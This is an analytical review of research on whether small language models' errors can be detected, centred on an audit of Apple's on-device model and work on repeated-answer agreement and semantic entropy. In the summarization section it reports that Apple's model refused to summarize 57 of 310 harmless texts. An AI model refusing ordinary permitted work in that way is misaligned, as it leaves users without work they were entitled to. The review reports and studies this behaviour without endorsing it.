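Apple (2025) introduced a framework that gives app developers direct access to this model. Some of Apple's published benchmarks describe specialized versions, such as one for summarizing, that other developers can't use. Pandey and colleagues tested the general version because it is the one outside apps can use. They mostly used the framework's constrained decoding, so the answers came in a fixed format.

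Three open-weight models of similar size, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3B, answered the same questions on a hosted service at temperature zero. Raising the temperature to 0.7 changed their error rates by at most 3.5 points and did not change the ranking.

About 2,900 factual questions came from TriviaQA and Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions. Another 110 questions had a false premise, such as asking for a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 answerable ones served as controls. The last set was 310 texts to summarize, including emails and news. Everything else was closed-book, meaning the model had to answer from memory.

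A program graded the short answers. It standardized the text of each factual answer and marked it correct only if it then matched the reference exactly. An abstention had to match a phrase on a list of ways to decline or challenge the question. GPT-4o mini judged the summaries. A second model agreed with it 88% of the time, but no person checked either model's judgments.

### Fifteen visible features

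The main test used 3,019 short answers that the model gave with a stated confidence of at least 80. Of these, 858 were correct and 2,161 were wrong. The researchers measured 15 features that a user could observe in a single answer, including its length, readability, hedging, specificity and stated confidence.

They first compared the features one at a time with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher on a feature than a random wrong one, minus the chance that it scores lower. The largest value, in either direction, was 0.052. Using that feature to pick the correct answer from such a pair would work about 52.6% of the time.

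A logistic regression trained on all 15 features together reached an AUROC of 0.548, and gradient boosting, a more flexible method, reached 0.566.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, since a small study can miss one. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists and checks whether the data rule it out. They set 0.60 as the lowest AUROC that would be even marginally useful for a filter, and the data ruled out a value that high for both classifiers.

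The 95% interval for the logistic regression runs from 0.525 to 0.571, which excludes the chance value of 0.5, so their description of the result as statistically indistinguishable from chance is slightly too strong. Right and wrong answers differ, but too little to be useful. If the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a filter that caught 20% of the wrong answers would also flag about 16% of the correct ones.

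The table compares the four models. The first two rows give AUROCs and the rest give percentages.

| Measure | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible features (logistic) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.591 | 0.641 |
| Stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Factual answers confident but wrong | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| False premises answered confidently | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
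| Summaries refused | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries grounded in the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

The paper claims that the Apple model's errors are harder to detect than any peer's, but its own figure for Gemma is 0.006 lower. That gap is too small to matter, so the two are tied. Ministral scored 0.641, which means a filter that caught 20% of its wrong answers would flag only about 9% of the correct ones. That is still a poor filter, but it means we can't assume that wrong answers look like right ones in every small model. The fixed form of the Apple model's answers may have removed some cues, but it can't fully explain the model's low score, because Gemma scored just as low on a hosted service.

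Of the 2,161 wrong answers, 108 (5%) were inventions in response to false premises. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes on questions that had an answer. If inventions about things that don't exist looked distinctive, the overall figure could easily hide it. The paper also does not explain why it counts 108 inventions when its rate of confident invention on the 110 false-premise questions implies 76.

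### Stated confidence, hedging and length

Asking the Apple model how sure it was did not help identify its wrong answers. Its stated confidence on the factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100. The AUROC of that confidence for separating correct answers from wrong ones was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, so the model was, if anything, marginally more confident when wrong.

The researchers also report an expected calibration error of 70.1 points, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They point out that a model that nearly always gives 99 as its confidence will almost automatically have a large gap. The figure mainly implies that the model got only about 29% of these questions right. The second row of the table shows that none of the other three models gave a useful confidence figure either.

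A separate test covered other signals that can be measured from a single answer. The model wrote freely in this test, because the fixed form suppresses the reasoning in which hedges would appear. The questions came from TriviaQA and from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The hedging measure compares phrases that express doubt with phrases that check the work.

| Signal (AUROC) | Trivia | Arithmetic |
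|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging measure | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both combined | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of response | 0.513 | 0.680 |

Response length helps detect wrong answers on arithmetic but not on trivia. The researchers think this is because length reflects difficulty only when the model writes out its reasoning. Hedging added nothing once they accounted for length. In their earlier work on large reasoning models, hedging had been more informative than length, so a developer can't assume that a signal tested on a large model will work on a phone. Only agreement between several answers to the same question worked well on both arithmetic and trivia.

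*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of factual questions and found that wrong answers tended to be longer. On trivia, the length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.640 for Llama and 0.729 for Mistral, compared with 0.513 for the Apple model. Some of this may come from the scoring, which counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is usually a sentence, while a correct trivia answer is often a name. But the models also often ignored instructions to be brief, and if a model pads its wrong answers, their length gives the reader a clue.

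That clue is unavailable when the answer is a bare value, because "12 March" is as long as "14 March" and neither includes working that could be measured.

### False premises and summaries

The Apple model confidently answered 69.1% of the 110 false-premise questions (95% interval 60% to 77%) and abstained on the other 30.9%. The abstentions show that it could decline, and they don't reflect general caution, since it refused only 0.7% of the answerable controls.

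The gap between the Apple model and its peers is harder to interpret. An invented answer with a stated confidence of 70 would not be counted. The Apple model also answered through a form. Usman's experiments showed that a form can make a model invent answers when it would otherwise decline, although the Apple model still abstained in nearly a third of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the different set-ups could affect comparisons between models.

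Llama 3.2 3B confidently answered 12.7% of these questions but invented answers to 42% of Roig's probes about missing facts. The two tests define invention differently, but the gap is a reason not to use a closed-book test to predict how a model will handle a missing due date. The strangeness of a question may make a model less likely to invent an answer, and that wouldn't help with an ordinary question about a lease's pet deposit.

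Summarizing is the only part of the audit where the model had a source to follow. The judge rated 86.2% of the Apple model's summaries as grounded, the highest share among the four models. But the Apple model refused to summarize 57 of the 310 texts, all of them harmless, while the other models refused none. Turning on Apple's more permissive setting for transforming text changed the outcome for one of 304 texts.

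The model refused to summarize more than 18% of the texts, so the 86.2% must be a share of the summaries it wrote. On that reading, it produced a grounded summary for about 218 of the 310 texts, or 70%, compared with 81% for Gemma and 74% for Llama. Which model is better depends on whether a missing summary is worse than a wrong one, though the user can at least see that a summary is missing.

An earlier study, *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026) by the non-profit AI Forensics, examined errors in the summaries themselves. It used short texts that mention two people and leave open which of them did something. In 900 such scenarios, Apple's model invented a link between one person and the action 15% of the time, and 72% of those links followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma 3 1B, a third of the size, invented a link in 6% of cases. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated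 stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes a text that doesn't specify which of two clients tested positive. The summary attributed the result to the client described as gay.

The researchers wrote the texts to be ambiguous, so 15% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary messages. But the summaries appear on lock screens without being requested, and readers have no reason to suspect that the original message was ambiguous.

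### How far the result reaches

The surface test is good evidence that, for this model and these questions, simple features of an answer do not reveal whether it is right. The paper also claims that no set of visible features would be useful, which a test of fifteen features and two classifiers can't establish. The features describe the form of an answer and largely ignore its content, so they would miss errors that any reader would catch, such as a reply that names a city when asked who wrote a novel.

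Strict grading could also have blurred the comparison by counting some correct answers as wrong. An exact match may reject "Sir Winston Churchill" if the reference is "Churchill". In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people judged 200 answers, chosen to include many on which two grading methods disagreed. A standard measure of word overlap, which is a related method, had an agreement score of only 0.14 with the people, while a language model used as a judge had 0.72.

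Misgraded answers would pull the AUROC toward 0.5. Suppose a share *m* of the "wrong" answers were really correct and looked like the other correct ones. The measured AUROC would then be

0.5*m* + (1 − *m*)*A*

where *A* is the true AUROC. With a measured value of 0.548, *A* would be 0.56 if a fifth of the "wrong" answers were misgraded, and just under 0.60 if half were. So misgrading of this kind would have to be enormous to hide a useful clue. It could also work the other way, since a grader that penalizes extra words makes "wrong" answers look longer than they should.

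The audit covers only Apple's model, and the researchers did not record which version of the model or operating system they used. The version matters because Apple has since announced replacements. According to Apple, one has 3 billion parameters, and another stores 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple's graders preferred the new 3-billion model's replies on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%. They graded truthfulness among other things, but an overall preference doesn't show how often the new model invents an answer, or whether its errors are any easier to see.

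For grounded questions, the biggest limitation is that the surface test involved no documents. There is little reason to expect a misread date to look stranger than a misremembered one, but the audit doesn't test this. The audit also had no human participants, and Pandey and colleagues claim only to have shown that the cues people would need to spot wrong answers are absent.

### Whether people notice

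People might do better than a classifier because they know things about the world, or worse because fluent writing persuades them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice exam items answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others were trivia answered by GPT-4o mini, usually in about two words before the explanation. People in the trivia group were told not to look anything up.

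The participants' estimates separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.589, 0.602 and 0.592 for the three models, only slightly better than guessing. The models' own probabilities, which the participants never saw, scored between 0.746 and 0.781. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the text.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's judgments improved. A developer can't get this benefit by having the Apple model put its stated confidence into words, because nearly every answer would begin with "I am sure."

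These were large models, and the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the human figures can't be compared directly with the audit's 0.548. They still make it less likely that readers routinely pick up a cue that the 15 features missed.

Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. A summary by epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one error. Unlike the trivia players, the physicians had the training to recognize the errors, but they were working through a queue of messages, which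 is closer to how people use such tools.

Whether readers notice a fabricated detail depends partly on what they are looking for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers assessed answers about scholarly papers in their own fields. The system often gave a valid reference a false identifier, journal or author. The experts rarely noticed, and one did only because the misprinted name was their own. When they worked from a list of error types, specific kinds of hallucination were among the errors they found most often. A false identifier in a real reference closely resembles a false due date in an otherwise correct description of an invoice.

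People may also overrate their ability to spot errors, because they remember only the ones they caught. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had encountered hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign, which suggests they were noticing the badly made ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

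*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant relation between the hallucinations its participants perceived and the real ones, and concludes that participants could not detect hallucinations. This conclusion is not convincing, because the estimate is so imprecise that participants could have been several times more likely to report a hallucination when one was present.

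People can catch most errors, however, when they have just seen the source. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a photograph for six seconds, then a sentence about it written by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Half of the sentences contained a clear error. The participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly and caught 86% to 91% of the errors, depending on the type of error.

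The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain. Within about a fifth of a second, wrong words that a participant went on to catch produced a stronger response than correct words or wrong words that the participant missed. The missed errors did not seem to attract extra attention even at this early stage. The task was designed to be easy, with a simple picture, one sentence and a direct question about whether they matched. Checking a date against a long email is more work, and many readers won't do it.

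### Dates and amounts

No published test seems to have repeated the audit's comparison on dates or amounts taken from documents. The closest evidence on dates comes from *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI systems that write medical notes from consultations. Two of them turned relative times into invented calendar dates. For example, a patient said the pain "started yesterday", and the note gave its onset as mid-morning on August 9, 2026. The study recorded 44 such cases, which came from about 20 distinct errors.

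A panel rated only 2 of the 44 errors as important, although the study's clinical rubric classed 12 as critical. The panel was rating errors that the study had already identified, so the ratings don't show whether readers would notice them. They do suggest that people may accept an invented date even when someone points it out. An invented exact date also seems more careful than the correct "yesterday".

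A customer can sometimes spot a wrong amount or date by comparing it with others in the same answer, which isn't possible if the answer gives only a due date. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) notes that related fields can contradict each other. Line items should add up to the subtotal, and an invoice's date should come before its due date. If the model reports that an invoice issued on 13 March was due on 12 March, the customer can see the mistake without opening the email.

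A proper test with people would not be hard to build. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) has a suitable design, though its reviewer is a language model. The reviewer checks short briefs on three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin, and can look up lines in the companies' financial statements. Each brief has either no error or one planted wrong figure, which may belong to an earlier period or another company, or have two digits swapped. Giving the same briefs to two groups of people, one with the statements and one without, would measure how much of the difficulty of spotting errors comes from how the answer looks and how much from the effort of checking it.

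## What variation between repeated answers measures

Agreement between repeated answers, which helped Pandey and colleagues detect errors on both trivia and arithmetic, depends on how much a model's answers vary.

"Sampling variance" can mean how much a model's answers to one question differ, for example whether it gives 12 March every time it reads the same email. It can also mean how much the total score changes between runs of a test, say from 60% to 64%. The two are easy to confuse because both involve repeating questions, but the score can stay steady while individual answers change, and neither kind of steadiness shows that the answers are right.

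### The chance that every answer repeats the error

Suppose a model reads the supplier's email and writes the wrong date, 12 March, with probability *q*. If the software starts afresh for each request, the answers are independent. The chance that two answers are both "12 March" is *q* × *q*, and the chance that *k* answers all are is

*q<sup>k</sup>*

| Chance of "12 March" each time | 2 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers |
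|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

At *q* = 0.9, a customer who asks five times gets five matching wrong dates more often than not. The customer would have to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer. That number rises to 299 at *q* = 0.99 and falls to five at *q* = 0.5.

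If the model instead spreads its guesses evenly over the 365 days of the year, the chance that five answers all give the same wrong date is 364 × (1/365)<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 18 billion. Repeating the question therefore detects scattered errors almost immediately but misses most stable ones.

The birthday question from Kalai and colleagues produced a scattered error. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would know that at least two were wrong, without knowing the right date. (Three attempts are too few to show how widely the model spreads its guesses. A model that chose evenly among just ten dates would also give three different ones 72% of the time.)

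Correct answers vary too, so a check that requires full agreement also rejects some of them. Suppose a model answers questions about the dates on 100 invoices. For 80 of them it gives the right date with a probability of 0.95, for 10 it repeats the same wrong date every time, and for the last 10 it guesses at random. A single answer to each question would be right 76% of the time. If the software shows a date only when five answers match, it shows about 62 right dates and 10 wrong ones, an accuracy of 86%. If it requires ten matching answers, it shows only 48 right dates and the same 10 wrong ones, and accuracy drops to 83%. Once the random guesses have been filtered out, requiring more matches lowers accuracy whenever the remaining errors repeat more consistently than the correct answers.

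### A steady score can be a bad one

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance arises when a model gives different answers to the same question. If the model gets a question right with probability *p*, that question contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to this variance, which is zero if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different set of questions would produce a different score.

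If a model always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong on a 100-question test, it scores 60% in every run, and the spread between runs is zero. If it has a 60% chance of getting each question right, it still averages 60%, but the standard deviation between runs is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 questions. The table also includes a much worse model and shows what the spread would be if each run used 100 new questions of the same kind.

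| Behavior on 100 questions | Average score | Spread, same questions | Spread, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 always right, 40 always wrong | 60% | 0 | 4.9 points |
| Each right 60% of the time | 60% | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 5 always right, 95 always wrong | 5% | 0 | 2.2 points |

A small spread between runs doesn't show that a model is accurate or that its score would hold up on other questions. A model that gets 95 questions wrong on every run has no spread. In one of Wang's examples, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. The two-question lead is still unreliable, because the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5.

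A score can stay the same across runs while the errors change. In the 60/40 case, the model might give the same 40 wrong dates in every run, or 40 new ones each time. The score is 60% either way, because the grader gives zero for any wrong date. Asking again would reveal the changing dates but not the repeated ones, so a developer who wants to know whether repeated questions would help detect errors has to keep the answers as well as the scores.

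Scores on a long test can also look steady when individual answers are unreliable. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 10,000 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score between runs is only about half a percentage point.

In practice, models' answers vary a good deal. Wang compared pairs of models across many tests and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. Comparing two models on the same questions lowers the data noise because it cancels much of the difficulty they share. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise, so it makes a comparison much more precise, although it doesn't correct any of the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points before a simple comparison can tell them apart. Averaging the answers and comparing the models question by question reduces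 that to 2 to 4 points.

A tester could also get steadier scores by lowering the temperature, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against this. Changing the temperature changes the average score as well as the noise, as Wang notes, so the tester would be measuring a model that behaves differently.

### Why the customer sees no variation

Most software shows one answer, so the customer has nothing to compare it with. The software may also run the model at a low temperature, so even a customer who asks again may see little variation.

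If the scores of "4" and "2" were swapped for the digit after the "1" in the due date, the model's most likely answer would be 12 March. Five answers would then all be "12 March" about one time in ten at temperature 1.0, about half the time at 0.5, and every time at zero. The model's scores are the same in all three cases, so full agreement at temperature zero is a result of the setting and is not evidence that the date is correct.

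Asking again in the same conversation is also a poor test, because the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this "snowballing", in which a model elaborates on its own earlier mistake. A fair test needs a new conversation each time and a temperature above zero.

### From voting to detection

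Researchers first used repeated answers to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out many solutions to the same problem, then took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning. They call this self-consistency. In one problem, a cyclist stops 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The model's most probable solution gave 40 miles, but sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. With 40 solutions per problem, accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, but only from 4.1% to 7.3% for the smallest model tested, which has 20 billion.

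The method relies on wrong solutions being less likely than right ones to reach the same answer. The researchers found that the share of solutions that agreed with the chosen answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using that share as a measure of uncertainty.

Voting fails if a wrong answer is the most common one. If a model writes the wrong date, "12 March", half the time and the correct date, "14 March", 40% of the time, collecting more votes only makes 12 March more certain to win. When DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK ten times, any vote among its answers would have produced a wrong number. The disagreement between the counts might still have warned a reader who looked at more than the winning answer.

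Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used repeated answers to detect fabrication in longer texts. They had GPT-3 write passages about 238 people at temperature zero, then write 20 more versions of each at temperature 1.0. In one variant of the method, a language model checks whether each version supports a given sentence of the original. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 4 of 20 further answers support "The invoice is due on 12 March" and 16 do not, the score is 0.8, which suggests the date is invented. The researchers found that LLaMA and a smaller version of GPT-3 couldn't do this checking effectively, but that matters less for a due date, since ordinary software can compare two dates.

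For free text, though, something has to decide which answers mean the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure called semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed further in the journal *Nature*. It has three steps:

1. The software asks the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1.0.
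2. A language model sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The software computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the groups.

The formula is

SE = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *p<sub>c</sub>* ln *p<sub>c</sub>*

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of group *c*. The main version estimates it from the probabilities the model gave to each answer. A simpler version, for models that don't reveal their probabilities, uses the share of answers in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

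Suppose a customer asks five times when the invoice is due and gets "14 March", "March 14", "It's due on 14 March", "14/3" and "12 March". The first four mean the same, so grouping the answers by meaning gives two groups with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50. If the software treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61, the highest value possible with five answers. The table compares this case with others.

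| Five answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 14 March (correct) five times | 0 |
| 14 March four times, 12 March once | 0.50 |
| 14 March twice, 12 March twice, 15 March once | 1.05 |
| Five different dates | 1.61 |
| 12 March (wrong) five times | 0 |

The top and bottom rows get the same value, and no better way of grouping the answers would separate them.

Grouping can also raise false alarms about dates. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and flagged the answer, although both answers were right.

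Generating repeated answers also takes time and computing power. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) says that generating ten answers per question takes too much computation to be practical in many cases. It reports a way of estimating semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. On a phone, five answers would require generating roughly five times as much text as one.

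### What semantic entropy leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues' method targets only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers "KRASG12C", which is right, and sometimes "KRASG12D". They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, falsehoods that training has rewarded, and systematic failures of reasoning.

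Their tests also differ from grounded questions. Some of their questions came from a reading test that supplies a passage with each question, but they withheld the passages because the models made too few errors with them. The version of the test they used also had no unanswerable questions. The study is good evidence that repeating a question can expose failures of memory, but it doesn't show what happens when a customer supplies an email with no due date.

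### What makes an error stable

One reason a model might repeat the same wrong value in every answer is that the value is a common default. If the supplier's email gives no payment term, the model might write "30 days" every time because that term is so common in its training text. The evidence for this is indirect, since the research on neurons that favor common tokens and Parikh's results on JSON don't involve invented payment terms or due dates.

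A misleading passage is a better-documented cause. Each new request gives the model the same email, so if the date of issue appears where a due date normally would, it can mislead the model every time. The names Setiawan planted were misleading in the same way. Kim and colleagues compare some of these errors to a well-known illusion in people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know it was Noah. The researchers suggest that associations within a prompt can similarly outweigh facts the model has learned.

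Rewording the question may expose such an error when repeating it doesn't. Kim and colleagues asked each question in up to 30 ways, with several instructions and temperatures, to see whether any version produced the right answer. Most questions settled into a category after about ten rewordings. Kim and colleagues call a confident error that no version corrects a "confabulation", but Farquhar and colleagues use the word differently. A wrong date that never changes could be a confabulation only in Kim and colleagues' sense, while a birthday that is different each time and never right could fit both definitions.

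The third cause is a misconception learned in training, such as a supplier's old payment term from an outdated web page. Rewording the question can't bring out a better value, because the model has none in memory. But a model can also be confidently wrong about something it has learned correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found such errors in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had consistently given the right answer when asked directly, but gave a wrong one with high certainty when the prompt was worded differently. These errors were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations, so a developer can't rely on a few rewordings to expose them.

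## Experiments that ask the same question many times

The strongest evidence that repetition helps comes from the on-device audit, where the visible features of a single answer had been almost no help in detecting its errors. Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model each question five times and measured how much the answers agreed. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on arithmetic, compared with 0.555 and 0.680 for the best single-answer signals on the same questions. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

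The researchers then built a wrapper, a small program that requests five answers to each question and withholds the reply if too few match. They used a separate set of questions to choose how many had to match. The wrapper needs only the model's answers, so any app developer could add one.

The wrapper worked best on questions with a false premise. Without it, the model confidently invented answers to 57 of 76 such questions (75%). With it, only two invented answers got through (2.6%). When the model has nothing to retrieve, it seems to guess something different each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

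The wrapper is only useful if it also lets good answers through, but the paper gives no figure for the 150 answerable questions that served as controls. The best evidence of how often it blocks good answers comes from a separate test on 103 ordinary factual questions.

### What the wrapper withholds

On those questions, the wrapper raised the accuracy of the answers shown from 42.7% to 82.8%, but it answered only 28.2% of the questions.

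| | Shown | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 54 | 59 |
| Total | 29 | 74 | 103 |

(The split of the right answers is approximate, because five answers may sometimes lead the wrapper to a right one where a single request would have given a wrong one.)

The wrapper stopped 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also about 20 of the 44 right ones. Someone who uses the model as a search aid would therefore lose nearly half of its good answers. Of the 29 answers that got through, 5 were still wrong, which is far too many for scheduling payments. With so few answers, the true accuracy of those that get through could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 92%.

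The model also has to generate 515 answers to show 29, or about 18 for each one the user sees. It can generate the five answers to a question at the same time, which shortens the wait, but the phone still has to compute all five. A developer could loosen the cut-off to show more answers, or use the wrapper only for questions where a mistake would be serious.

On the factual questions, the wrapper finds the quarter or so that the model usually answers correctly. This is a fairer description than Pandey and colleagues' statement that it "recovers" reliability.

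### Certain errors about known facts

The five wrong answers that got through are the kind that repetition can't catch. Two papers from 2025 went looking for such errors in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They are Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and Simhi and colleagues' *HACK*, by a larger team that includes all five researchers from the other paper. Both wanted errors that ignorance could not explain, so they looked only at questions to which the model knew the answer. They found them in three steps:

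1. To test knowledge, the researchers asked each question six times, once at temperature zero and five times at 0.5. If all six answers were right, they counted the model as knowing the fact. If all six were wrong, they counted it as not knowing.
2. To provoke errors, they put different text in front of the questions the model knew. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, this was either a child's request for help with a school project or a passage, with deliberate typos, about two students who only need to scrape through a test. *HACK* added ordinary prompts, such as instructions to be clear and accurate.
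3. To measure certainty, they used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which is the only one of the three that relies on repeated answers. They placed the cut-off where it misclassified the fewest answers, treating a certain error and an uncertain correct answer as equally bad.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When the prompt also included an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, the model answered "Arctic fox".

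*HACK* checked the knowledge test by steering the models' internal states toward correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts the test classed as known, but only 5% to 7% of those on facts it classed as unknown. Steering can't supply a fact that the model lacks, so the difference supports the test, although the 5% to 7% corrected suggests that it misclassifies some questions.

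Changing the prompt made the models get wrong 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Of these errors, 9% to 43% passed the cut-off for certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives a similar range, 10% to 40%.

Those percentages are shares of the errors on facts the model knows, not of all its errors. On 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, one of the two sets in *HACK*, Mistral 7B would get about 311 right in all six attempts, 642 wrong in all six, and 47 right in some attempts and wrong in others. An ordinary change of prompt would make it miss about 28 of the 311. About 11 of those 28 errors would count as certain by the probability of the first token, and about 6 by semantic entropy. So the model does make certain errors about facts it knows, but they are few compared with the 642 questions it never got right.

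Some of those 642 errors may be just as stable. The knowledge test recorded only whether each answer was right, so it doesn't show whether the model gave the same wrong answer six times or six different ones. However, these models seldom alternated between right and wrong answers at a temperature of 0.5.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also compared three filters that withhold uncertain answers. The filter based on repeated sampling let through the most errors about known facts. The filter based on the first token's probability did better and needs only one answer, but app developers can't use it on a model like Apple's, which doesn't expose token probabilities.

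Chat versions of the models gave their errors higher probabilities than the basic versions did. About a fifth of the Mistral chat model's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, compared with 0.5 or more for about a fifth of the basic model's errors. Most people use chat versions, so the results for basic models probably understate the problem.

Rewording the prompt can still remove many of the errors a model makes with certainty. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the sets of these errors under two different prompts overlapped by 18%, compared with 6% for randomly chosen errors. If the two sets are about the same size, roughly three in ten of the certain errors under one prompt are also certain errors under the other. The rest may have become correct or just less certain, so a second prompt is worth trying.

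### The same wrong option in five wordings

Resampling repeats the same prompt to test how much the answer varies by chance. Rewording tests how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording, usually at temperature zero so that chance doesn't also change the answer.

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested rewording on five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that run on an ordinary computer. The questions came from three medical sets, 200 from each. The models received each question in five versions: in the original wording, in formal language, in plain language, with an instruction to answer as a physician taking an exam, and with almost no instructions.

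Gemma 2, the smallest model at 2 billion parameters, gave the most consistent answers. On 200 questions from a US medical licensing exam, each worded five ways, it chose the same option all five times for 127 questions, and that option was wrong for 77 of them. One question described a woman whose chest pain often woke her at night. Gemma chose propranolol all five times, but the right treatment was a nitrate.

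That leaves about 50 right answers among the 127 questions that got the same answer under all five wordings, or 39%. Gemma's accuracy on all 200 questions, taking the most common answer to each, was 40%. A user therefore could not judge from agreement across wordings whether Gemma was right.

Hariprasad concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent, but most of the evidence compares one model with another. For example, Gemma 2 was more consistent than Llama 3.2 but scored lower. A developer who has already chosen a model needs to know whether that model's consistent answers are right more often than its inconsistent ones. The count of 77 makes it possible to check this for Gemma on one exam, but the other models could differ.

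Of the three sets, PubMedQA comes closest to asking grounded questions. It pairs each question with the abstract of a medical paper, and the model has to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" from that evidence. Gemma gave the same answer to all five wordings of 101 of the 200 questions, but its most common answer was right for only 66. So at least 35 of the 101 unanimous answers were wrong, even though the evidence was in the text.

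### Agreement in 265,000 answers

The largest of these studies, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), analyzed 265,000 answers from three commercial models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers by resampling, asking each question 50 times at temperature 1.0. Half of the work used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rest used AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

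Agreement and correctness were only loosely correlated in every test. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that higher agreement always came with a better chance of being correct.

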